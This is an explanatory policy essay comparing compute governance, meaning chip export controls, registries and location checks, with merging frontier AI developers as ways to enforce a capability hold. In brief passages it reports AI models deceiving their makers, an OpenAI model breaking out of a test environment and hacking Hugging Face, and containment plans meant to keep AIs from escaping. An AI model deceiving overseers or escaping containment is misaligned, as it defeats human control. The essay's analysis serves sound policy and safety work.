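# Compute governance as a substitute for consolidating frontier AI developers

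## Holding AI capability steady: one developer or many

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through its computing power, or compute. It sets rules for who may own AI chips, what the owners may use them for, and how an authority checks that use. One of its most demanding proposed uses is to enforce a capability hold, a period in which no covered developer may build or use AI above a set capability level. The alternative is consolidation, which brings all development of the most capable models into one project. Some writers on AI policy think that control over compute could achieve the same result as consolidation while the companies stay separate.

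### Making and using a frontier model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, stored and processed on specialised chips. Training creates or changes those numbers by running examples through the model, measuring its errors, adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the errors, and repeating. Each arithmetic operation on a chip is one FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached, which requires data centers full of chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

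After training, the developer runs the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. Customers pay for inference, and developers also use it themselves to run AI agents that write code and do research.

Developers use much of their compute for things other than serving customers and the final training run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the making of a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). By its account, most progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and their speed depends mostly on how many experiments they can run and how fast. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how a developer might divide its compute: 64%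 on research to raise capability, 19% on serving customers, 4% on filters against misuse, 4% on other research such as safety, and 7% idle. If real developers divide their compute in a similar way, a rule that covers only the largest training runs would miss much of what raises capability.

AI systems do a growing share of this work. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. This use of AI to build better AI is called AI research automation. Its extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and trains its own successor without human direction.

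### Reasons for a hold

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. The basic worry is that capability will advance faster than this research. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities that safe development depends on: developing new capability safely, judging how risky a given step is, and holding capability back when the first two fall short. Holding capability steady is a strong form of the third.

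In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models do show failings such as deception. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

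A second answer is that AI models can now help with alignment research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open alignment problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The experiment is good evidence that AI can speed up alignment work where somebody can write down what success looks like, but much weaker evidence that it can speed up work where nobody can.

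The hold therefore aims for models capable enough to do useful alignment research but not capable enough to escape human control. The most detailed account is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 to set out a policy programme it calls Plan A. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarises it, the United States and China let capability rise slowly to about the level of the best human experts, then hold it there for up to ten years while very large numbers of these AIs work on alignment. The AIs run in sealed data centers, where other AIs and human staff monitor them. The plan doesn't require anyone to trust them fully, because the safety case rests mainly on their inability to get out. The same precautions would not contain a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, so the scenario delays building one until 2040, after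 the alignment work has succeeded.

People disagree about how long a hold would have to last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and does not believe that developers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI help. Whether the hold must last two years or ten matters a great deal for any enforcement method that weakens with time.

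### Why developers do not stop alone

Suppose two developers both believe that a hold would make everyone safer. If only one stops, it loses customers and influence, and the world gets much the same models a little later from the less cautious developer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Anthropic makes the same point about itself, saying that one lab could pause immediately but that this would mainly change who the front-runner is.

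The label may not be quite right. Anthropic also expects it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. A developer that really has that preference faces what game theorists call an assurance problem, and will cooperate once it is sure the others will. Developers who want to stop together and lack only proof of each other's good faith need inspection, while those who would still cheat after everyone else had stopped need an authority that can make them stop. Anthropic itself gives a reason to plan for cheating. A developer that continued in secret while others paused could inherit the lead, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

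In the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society may need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

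The list of signatories grew after publication to more than 1,300 (1,324, according to Willison). They were a small share of employees but included many senior people, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces a count from the first evening that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn headcounts. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

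The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that they do not want a pause but want the ability to have one later. This allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about whether it was time for a pause. It also drew criticism from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, who thought the wording was soft and the phrase "emerging risks" too vague about what the signatories fear.

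Other critics doubted the premise. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky ("They could just stop") and the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. OpenAI's experience partly supports Sinofsky. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had paused its own model training after its models broke out of a test environment that month and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. A developer can therefore stop, at least briefly and after an alarming incident, but OpenAI's pause did not bind its rivals, which were Catalini's concern.

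People who support pacing do not necessarily support a hold. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when AIs above a given capability level arrive in a given jurisdiction. A hold is the strictest version, in which none arrive while it lasts. Anthropic's chief, Amodei, wants pacing but rejects a hold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland, by contrast, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

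### Two routes to the same hold

Putting every frontier AI developer under one command, through a merger, a nationalization or a joint undertaking, removes the rivals. The decision to stop becomes an internal one, and nobody inside the project gains a competitive lead by ignoring it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It recommends, among other priorities, keeping the freedom to turn away from rapid development if the evidence suggests that nobody can do it safely. A government with a single project could in principle use that freedom as soon as it decided to.

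Compute governance leaves competing developers in place and controls the AI chips they all need. In Plan A, the United States and China direct the few companies that design and make these chips to sell only to licensed customers, trace the chips already sold, and move nearly all of them into data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. Existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, keep training and selling models under a common capability ceiling. The plan also aims to let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, which is close to the opposite of consolidation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty text for a stricter regime that could postpone superintelligence for decades, and acknowledges that no government will adopt it immediately.

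To substitute for consolidation, compute governance has to hold AI capability as steady, and for as long, without common ownership or command. Slowing progress is not enough. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping the share of compute used for capability research at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they propose the cap as a way to allow time for a more durable regime.

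The comparison also has to be between measures of the same geographic scope. A merger of American companies leaves Chinese developers free to continue, and so do American rules on American data centers. Comparing a national merger with a global chip treaty, or a global merger with national chip rules, would let the choice of examples decide the result. A single project would still need compute controls, because somebody has to stop outsiders from assembling enough chips to start a second one. The case for compute governance is that it makes putting developers under common command unnecessary.

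### The argument in six premises

No single author makes the full case for substitution, so the version below is reconstructed from several, some of whom would reject parts of it.

1. Gains at the frontier need large amounts of compute, and governments can find and limit that compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. The rest would be undeclared compute, chips that no monitoring authority knows about.

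2. Rules can block the uses of compute that raise capability and still leave room for alignment work. This is harder than it sounds, since both kinds of research run on the same chips and increasingly use the same AI agents. An agent that can design a good alignment experiment can probably design a good capability experiment too.

3. Limiting compute limits capability for as long as the hold must last. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, works against this. Astral Codex Ten warns that AIs that now take a city-sized data center to train may one day need only the hardware of a university lab, at which point anyone could hide a project.

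4. Outsiders can check that several rivals are complying. Amodei's proposal relies on embedded auditors, outside assessors with employee-level access to a developer's systems and staff. Plan A relies on monitoring equipment in data centers that would take a year or two to get ready.

5. An authority can stop breaches about as reliably as the head of a single project could. Inside one project, a manager can order a training run to end. Between rivals, detection may only open an argument, and Anthropic notes that a credible pause has to settle in advance what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

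6. The cost in intrusion and legitimacy is no higher than that of consolidation. Inspectors in every large data center are a heavy imposition. A single body with the world's only frontier models is a heavy concentration of power, and the AI Futures Project fears that outcome nearly as much as loss of control. Neither route escapes the question in the title of Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which objects to leaving the answer to Amodei, whose own company is currently winning the race.

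The full claim needs all six, but a failure would not always favour consolidation. If training comes to need so few chips that access to them no longer matters, a single project cannot hold back outsiders either. If regulators cannot tell alignment research from capability research, the hold might stand but achieve little. A unified project would have to draw the same line among its own staff, though with a much better view of what they were doing. Weak inspection and slow enforcement, however, are problems that common command is supposed to solve, so if they turn out to be severe among separate developers, the case for merging them gets stronger.

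## What consolidation means and what it would achieve

Strict regulation can look like consolidation, and people disagree about where to draw the line between them. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson use a narrow definition in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They count development as centralized only if a single project does the pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Under this definition, a regulator that decides which training runs may go ahead does not make development centralized.

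A commenter on the note argued that regulation strong enough to stop a race needs a central process to decide who can train which models, when and by what methods, and that such a system should also be called centralization. Davidson replied that the narrow meaning fits what he and Hadshar worry about, which is one project with sole control of an enormously powerful technology. The commenter is right that an authority able to refuse any training run holds a lot of power. But the narrow definition lets us ask whether compute governance can replace consolidation. On the wide definition, compute governance strict enough to enforce a hold would itself be consolidation.

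A capability hold requires a stricter definition of consolidation, because developers also raise capability after pre-training, by training a model further on particular tasks. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that does only pre-training and safety testing, and must share models slightly behind the best with private companies, which adapt them and sell access. They count this as one project. During a hold, though, several companies could still raise capability under this arrangement, so consolidation has to mean that a single body does all training of frontier models, at every stage.

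### Hard cases

A government could consolidate frontier AI development without any company changing hands, by requiring a licence for frontier training and granting only one. This would be easier to undo than a merger, because the unlicensed companies would keep their staff and perhaps their chips, and the government could license a second developer later.

Separate companies might instead keep their chips in shared sites that the state monitors, roughly as in Plan A. Whoever controls the power supply could then shut them all down at once, which is one of the main attractions of consolidation. But this is compute governance rather than consolidation, because the site operator can only stop the machines. The companies still choose their own research, keep their methods from each other and profit from getting ahead.

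Giving the government small stakes in AI companies would fall short of consolidation. By July 2026, OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a* (Moon, 2026) describes a wider version, floated by OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, in which all the leading AI companies would give 5% to US sovereign funds. A 5% shareholder cannot order a company to stop a training run, and several companies would still be training frontier models.

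Governments can also have considerable control without owning anything. The White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, apparently because it worried about hacking and whether Anthropic had enough compute to serve both the government and more customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* treats the request as a kind of regulation. *Soft Nationalization*, an online discussion of how Washington might control AI companies, questions whether ownership would be worth the legal and political trouble for a government that can already get what it wants. Ownership would help with a hold only if the government used it to put all frontier training under one command.

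### Forms of consolidation

Companies could merge by agreement, although antitrust law normally discourages monopolies. A state could also nationalize them, but that need not produce a single project. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders propose turning the two companies into public agencies if they fail financially. Something like national laboratories would take over their research, and their data centers would become locally or regionally owned utilities. The essay also allows for private laboratories to remain, so the government could own two frontier developers and still have competitors at home.

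The most detailed account of a forced merger is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). In it, the best model of a leading American company, OpenBrain, turns out to be deceiving its makers. In one of two endings, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts the model off and trains a more transparent but less capable one, which multiplies the speed of AI research by 20 instead of 70. Meanwhile, a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is catching up.

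To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government emergency powers over industry. The government effectively closes the frontier projects of the next five American companies and has them sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders bring no lawsuits, accept token payments and join the merged project. A committee of five to ten executives and five to ten officials runs it.

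The merger lets OpenBrain slow down, as it had already decided to do, without losing to China, but it does not produce a hold. By February 2028, about three months later, the merged project has a model that multiplies research speed by 200, against 150 for DeepCent's. *AI 2027* is a forecast and explicitly not a recommendation, and a story cannot show what a real government would do. But it is easy to believe that a government that merges its companies to stay ahead of a foreign rival would have an incentive to keep the project moving fast. Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that some of the same writers later worked on Plan A, which keeps the companies separate.

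Several countries could also run a project together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* bases its proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, own the resulting models, and forbid members from training any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without its approval.

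The voting rules affect how easily such a project could stop. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centers, so one government could perhaps force a halt that the others opposed. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept this.

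The Intelsat plan aims for at least a short monopoly, to give the project "breathing space" while AI is improving fastest. On this view, even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable, a much more modest goal than a hold of several years. In a later footnote, the author is more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

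*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure international laboratory with a legal monopoly on advanced AI, and suggests a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on any training run outside it. *AI 2027* estimates that GPT-4, which was already in public use when the paper was written, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or twenty times the cap. Signatory governments would make cloud-computing companies block runs above the cap and would restrict the supply of chips to countries that didn't join.

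Researchers inside MAGIC would first try to build provably safe systems as capable as existing models. If that worked, they would slowly move to more capable systems; otherwise they would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. This plan is very close to a capability hold, which makes MAGIC a better test of what consolidation could achieve than a national project whose purpose is to win.

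Hausenloy and colleagues accept that one central laboratory, as in MAGIC, would probably make slower progress on safety than a variety of research groups. They suggest that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might help, though with some loss of security and control. A project that halved the pace of alignment research would need a hold twice as long to get the same benefit. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether governments would agree to MAGIC.

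### What one project gives a hold

A merger removes the domestic rivals who would gain from a pause, although foreign developers can still use the pause to catch up. The merged developer can decide to pause on its own, whereas separate developers would all have to agree.

Whether that decision holds depends on the people who make it. In *AI 2027*, one changed vote on the committee would have produced a tie, and a similar committee can vote to start again.

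The managers of a merged project also know more about its work than an inspector would. They approve the experiments, read the results and can ask the researcher in the next room what a piece of code is for. After the merger in *AI 2027*, every member of the oversight committee can read the logs of all interactions with the models, apart from customers' data. This access is meant to stop members from plotting against each other, but it would also help them notice if somebody was secretly using AI agents to build a stronger model.

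Security should also improve. A thief who steals a frontier model can develop it further, whatever its original owner has promised, and each separate developer gives thieves another target. The commenter who objected to the narrow definition illustrated this with invented numbers. If an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking into one central project, and a 33% chance against each of three separate ones because the attacker's effort is divided, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Each of the three would have to cut its own risk to about 21% to match the central project's overall risk of 50%. The calculation assumes that the break-ins are independent and that the three companies' models are equally worth stealing. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true.

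### Hadshar and Davidson's case against centralizing

Hadshar and Davidson weigh gains like these against the costs and tentatively oppose a single Western project, though they are writing about AGI development in general, not about a hold. They doubt that a merger would much reduce racing between Western developers, because teams inside one project can still race each other and regulation might have restrained the separate companies anyway. Competition can also help safety. Rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and may build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

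It is unclear how consolidation would affect the race with China. Pooling American compute should speed up American development, and a longer lead would make a later pause less risky. But a single project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might centralize in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if Washington had created the project to beat China, it would find a pause politically harder when one was most needed. This last risk matters most to people who want consolidation in order to make a pause possible, since it could defeat that aim.

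They are also unsure about security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, and more money and government help to defend them. It would also be a more valuable target, likely to attract more serious attacks and attract them earlier. If it grew large enough, it might have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. They guess that centralizing would do more to keep models away from ordinary criminals than from China, which has the skill and would have a stronger motive.

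For Hadshar and Davidson, the deciding consideration is the concentration of power. A single project without competitors would have less reason to sell its best systems, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would also work more closely with the government than several companies could, since there is only one President to work with. In the worst case, a small group could seize permanent control, perhaps by training the AI to be secretly loyal to them. Checks and balances might help, but as policies they would be much easier to remove than companies' need to compete. Hadshar and Davidson also ask what would stop a project that had become enormously powerful from ignoring those checks.

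They consider this verdict tentative, and think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They say they could be wrong if governments can secure one project but not several, if regulation fails to restrain the race between companies, or if the danger from misaligned AI outweighs the danger from concentrated power. They put the risk from misalignment below 10%, though, which they say is lower than many people's estimates.

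Hadshar and Davidson dispute the view that centralization is coming anyway, which would make the question moot. They say rising training costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the market and both cover their costs. Heavy government involvement doesn't require a single project either, since governments can also work through defence contracts and partnerships.

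Critics in the comments thought the note was too hopeful about competition. The commenter already mentioned had seen no race to the top on safety, saying that companies were publishing safety research with little direct bearing on their products and that their policies for handling dangerous models were weak or missing. They compared each independent attempt at AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. If each project had a 5% chance of producing a catastrophic system, three independent projects would have about a 14% chance of producing at least one.

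Davidson answered that one responsible developer can also rescue the others, for instance by finding an alignment method everybody can use or by producing convincing experimental evidence of danger. He later said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six. The urn argument matters for a hold mainly when the hold breaks or ends, because nobody builds anything above the ceiling while everyone obeys it.

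The note supports compute governance less than its verdict suggests. Its case against centralizing relies on the claim that regulating the race between Western projects is "pretty feasible". The argument for compute governance depends largely on the same claim, but the note offers little evidence for it. The case against centralizing also depends on the note's low estimate of misalignment risk. Somebody who wants a hold lasting years probably thinks the risk is higher, and could accept everything else in the note and still prefer a single project.

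### The nationalization debate of 2026

In 2026 nationalization became an active political issue in the United States, but much of the argument was about who should profit from AI. On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and give Americans voting rights, board seats and dividends. Three days later President Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). The government already had stakes in Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that no legal mechanism existed for taking stakes in the AI companies.

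Half the votes in every leading developer would give the fund real control, unlike the 5% that Altman suggested. The fund might be able to tell all of them to stop at once. But it would exist partly to pay dividends, and a halt would probably reduce them, so a government that bought into AI for the money would have a new reason to let capability rise. Schneier and his co-author support public ownership for a different reason. They want AI that serves the public instead of investors and aims at usefulness rather than AGI. This could slow the frontier as a side effect, but their case doesn't rest on catastrophic danger.

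The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for nationalization partly because he thinks AI is dangerous. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published on 30 October, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to its present owners. It cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman is also angry about lost jobs and the character of the people in charge. When readers took the column for a bailout proposal, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and named the Defense Production Act as the means. Seizing the companies would let the government order a hold, but the government could just as well use the models as weapons.

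Someone can want to slow AI development without supporting nationalization. Amodei told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), "We need to slow down." Bolt's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (2026) reports that he is uneasy about private companies building AI but prefers some form of joint governance to control by government alone. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, opposed even the proposals about ownership and warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) links the calls for state control to a long history of similar demands about earlier information technologies.

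So the political momentum behind public ownership is weak evidence that consolidation for a hold is becoming easier. The largest proposals would change who owns the developers but leave them competing, and a government could carry out those proposals in full without anyone agreeing to stop.

### Keeping everyone else out

A single project commands only its own staff, so the detailed plans for one include some way of dealing with outsiders.

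One way is sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) would pair the American effort from the start with offensive counterintelligence to disrupt similar projects abroad. In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks and the precautions China takes against them slow DeepCent by about 25% and later by 40%. Even with the larger slowdown, DeepCent advances at more than half speed, which is too fast for a country that wants to pause its own development for years. The scenario also shows how dangerous an excluded rival can be. China, with a fifth of OpenBrain's compute, wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war to get one. The two governments discuss a joint project and an international regulator, but neither trusts the other to comply, and they reach no agreement. The United States then tightens its export controls and requires location tracking and other tamper-resistant controls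 on all chips.

Another way is to pay other countries not to build frontier AI themselves. The Intelsat plan reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries in good standing, which must verifiably refrain from training models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. Countries that break the rule lose their share and all AI-related trade. This might well satisfy a country with little chance of building frontier AI itself. It seems less likely to satisfy China. The plan invites China to join but leaves it out of the founding group, and gives the United States a majority of the votes.

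MAGIC relies on the cap on computing power, together with controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, says explicitly that the global cap would let the laboratory do its research without being drawn into a race. Without the cap, the world's only legal AGI project would have to choose between keeping to its own ceiling and staying ahead of illegal projects.

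If controls on compute can keep a determined state from building frontier AI, they might also be able to hold a few American companies at a ceiling, which would weaken the case for consolidation. One reason they might not is that inspectors would have a different task. Outsiders under MAGIC's cap may not train anything near the frontier, so inspectors mainly have to find large collections of chips and check that nobody is using them for a big training run. During a hold, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would each legally keep an enormous stock of chips, and inspectors would have to distinguish permitted research on them from forbidden research. A merger would give that job to the project's own managers, who may themselves want to go faster.

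## Controlling who has AI chips

Governments' ability to find and limit the compute that frontier AI needs depends heavily on chips being physical objects. Anyone with access to a training method or a finished model can copy it quickly, but an AI chip has to be manufactured, sold, shipped, installed and powered, and each step gives a government a chance to notice the chip or stop it.

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and seventeen co-authors set out this idea at length in 2024. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of that work by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, lists four properties that make compute governable. Large-scale AI development is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centers that draw a great deal of power. Compute is excludable because a government can refuse chips to a particular buyer or take them away, which is much harder with data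 or algorithms. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and work out how many operations per second they can perform. The supply chain is concentrated, with several steps each controlled by a few companies or just one.

A frontier training run is hard to hide because it needs a big data center, but a few servers in a warehouse are easy to hide, and somebody can assemble a large stock of chips from small shipments. Heim and his co-authors admit that many of the mechanisms they discuss have had only cursory study. Rules about large amounts of compute also miss dangerous models that need little of it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. A hold on the most capable general models can work despite that gap, but other policies would have to address the risks from specialised models.

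### Where a government can step in

The supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company that makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture advanced AI chips. Nvidia and a few other American companies design the chips. Server makers such as Dell build them into computers, which data center operators install and then use or rent out. According to a 2023 essay in Asterisk, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make advanced AI chips.

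Controls on chipmaking machines take years to have their full effect and don't affect chips that already exist, but they are the main way to limit the chip supply of a country that makes its own. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips, and has switched on part of it. Refusing to sell Nvidia chips to China doesn't affect a site like that. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States and its allies both tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment and close gaps in the rules on chips.

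When a factory makes certain advanced chips, US rules presume that they are for AI data centers, and so need a licence, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The presumption is meant to stop a company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips from designing its own and having a foreign factory make them.

Most existing controls apply at the point of sale, through export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence and who can get one. Its policy has changed direction several times. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated that exporters also need a licence to sell to Chinese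 companies' foreign subsidiaries, a requirement in force since November 2023.

The January rule also limits supply. A seller may ship to China and Macau "no more than 50%" of what it ships of the same product to customers in the United States, according to the Federal Register text. The limit rises with American sales, so it restricts China's share rather than the total number of chips. A hold might need a limit on the total, perhaps a cap on how many new chips anyone may install. Heim and his co-authors suggest a milder version, in which governments would buy a large reserve of compute and release more or less of it to adjust the pace of AI progress. Current US chip policy includes no such reserve.

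A chip registry would record who owns each chip after the first sale. Manufacturers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. Under the Asterisk proposal, a government agency or some other body would store these numbers with the owners' names, update the list whenever a chip changed owners, and note which chips had broken or gone out of use. States already keep similar records of cars and nuclear material, so the technical problem is modest. Getting every owner to report honestly is harder, including owners in countries whose governments don't want to help.

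Without a registry, governments have to rely on the seller to find out where AI chips are. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports collected in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that further visits had accounted for substantially all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Outsiders cannot easily check these claims because the only inventory of the chips belongs to Nvidia, which sold them.

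### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent many of the chips they were not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014, long before companies trained frontier models in rented data centers. Under this interpretation, Megaspeed's main business was lawful. It bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

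BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes much of this gap. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or moves them within or between foreign countries, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of the more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule applies wherever the data center is located. BIS will consider applications case by case, and has exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see.

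Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the rule starts to apply at roughly 760 H100s, far below the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier training run. To prevent customers from avoiding the threshold by splitting their work, BIS adds up the computing power of data centers whose networks let them share work as one system.

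A data center owner that bought its chips for permitted customers also needs a licence to start serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the sale. BIS may act against countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them or requiring more licences. The same rule formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

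Shipments already on their way on 19 November can arrive without the new licence until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The public can comment until 19 January. Commerce used its powers under a 2018 law to put the rule into force before asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

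It's too early to know how well the rule will work, but it has already affected business. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud deals that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. The firm's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) adds that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order, and that banks have put related loans on hold. So companies that want to stay within the law are taking the rule seriously. But its effect on companies already willing to break the law depends a lot on whether anyone can tell where a chip has gone.

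### Checking where a chip is

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. The most detailed assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It judges the available methods on accuracy, resistance to tampering, and whether regulators can verify the result and repeat the check. The two methods that did best were physical inspections and a technique that uses pings, which are short messages a computer sends to test a connection.

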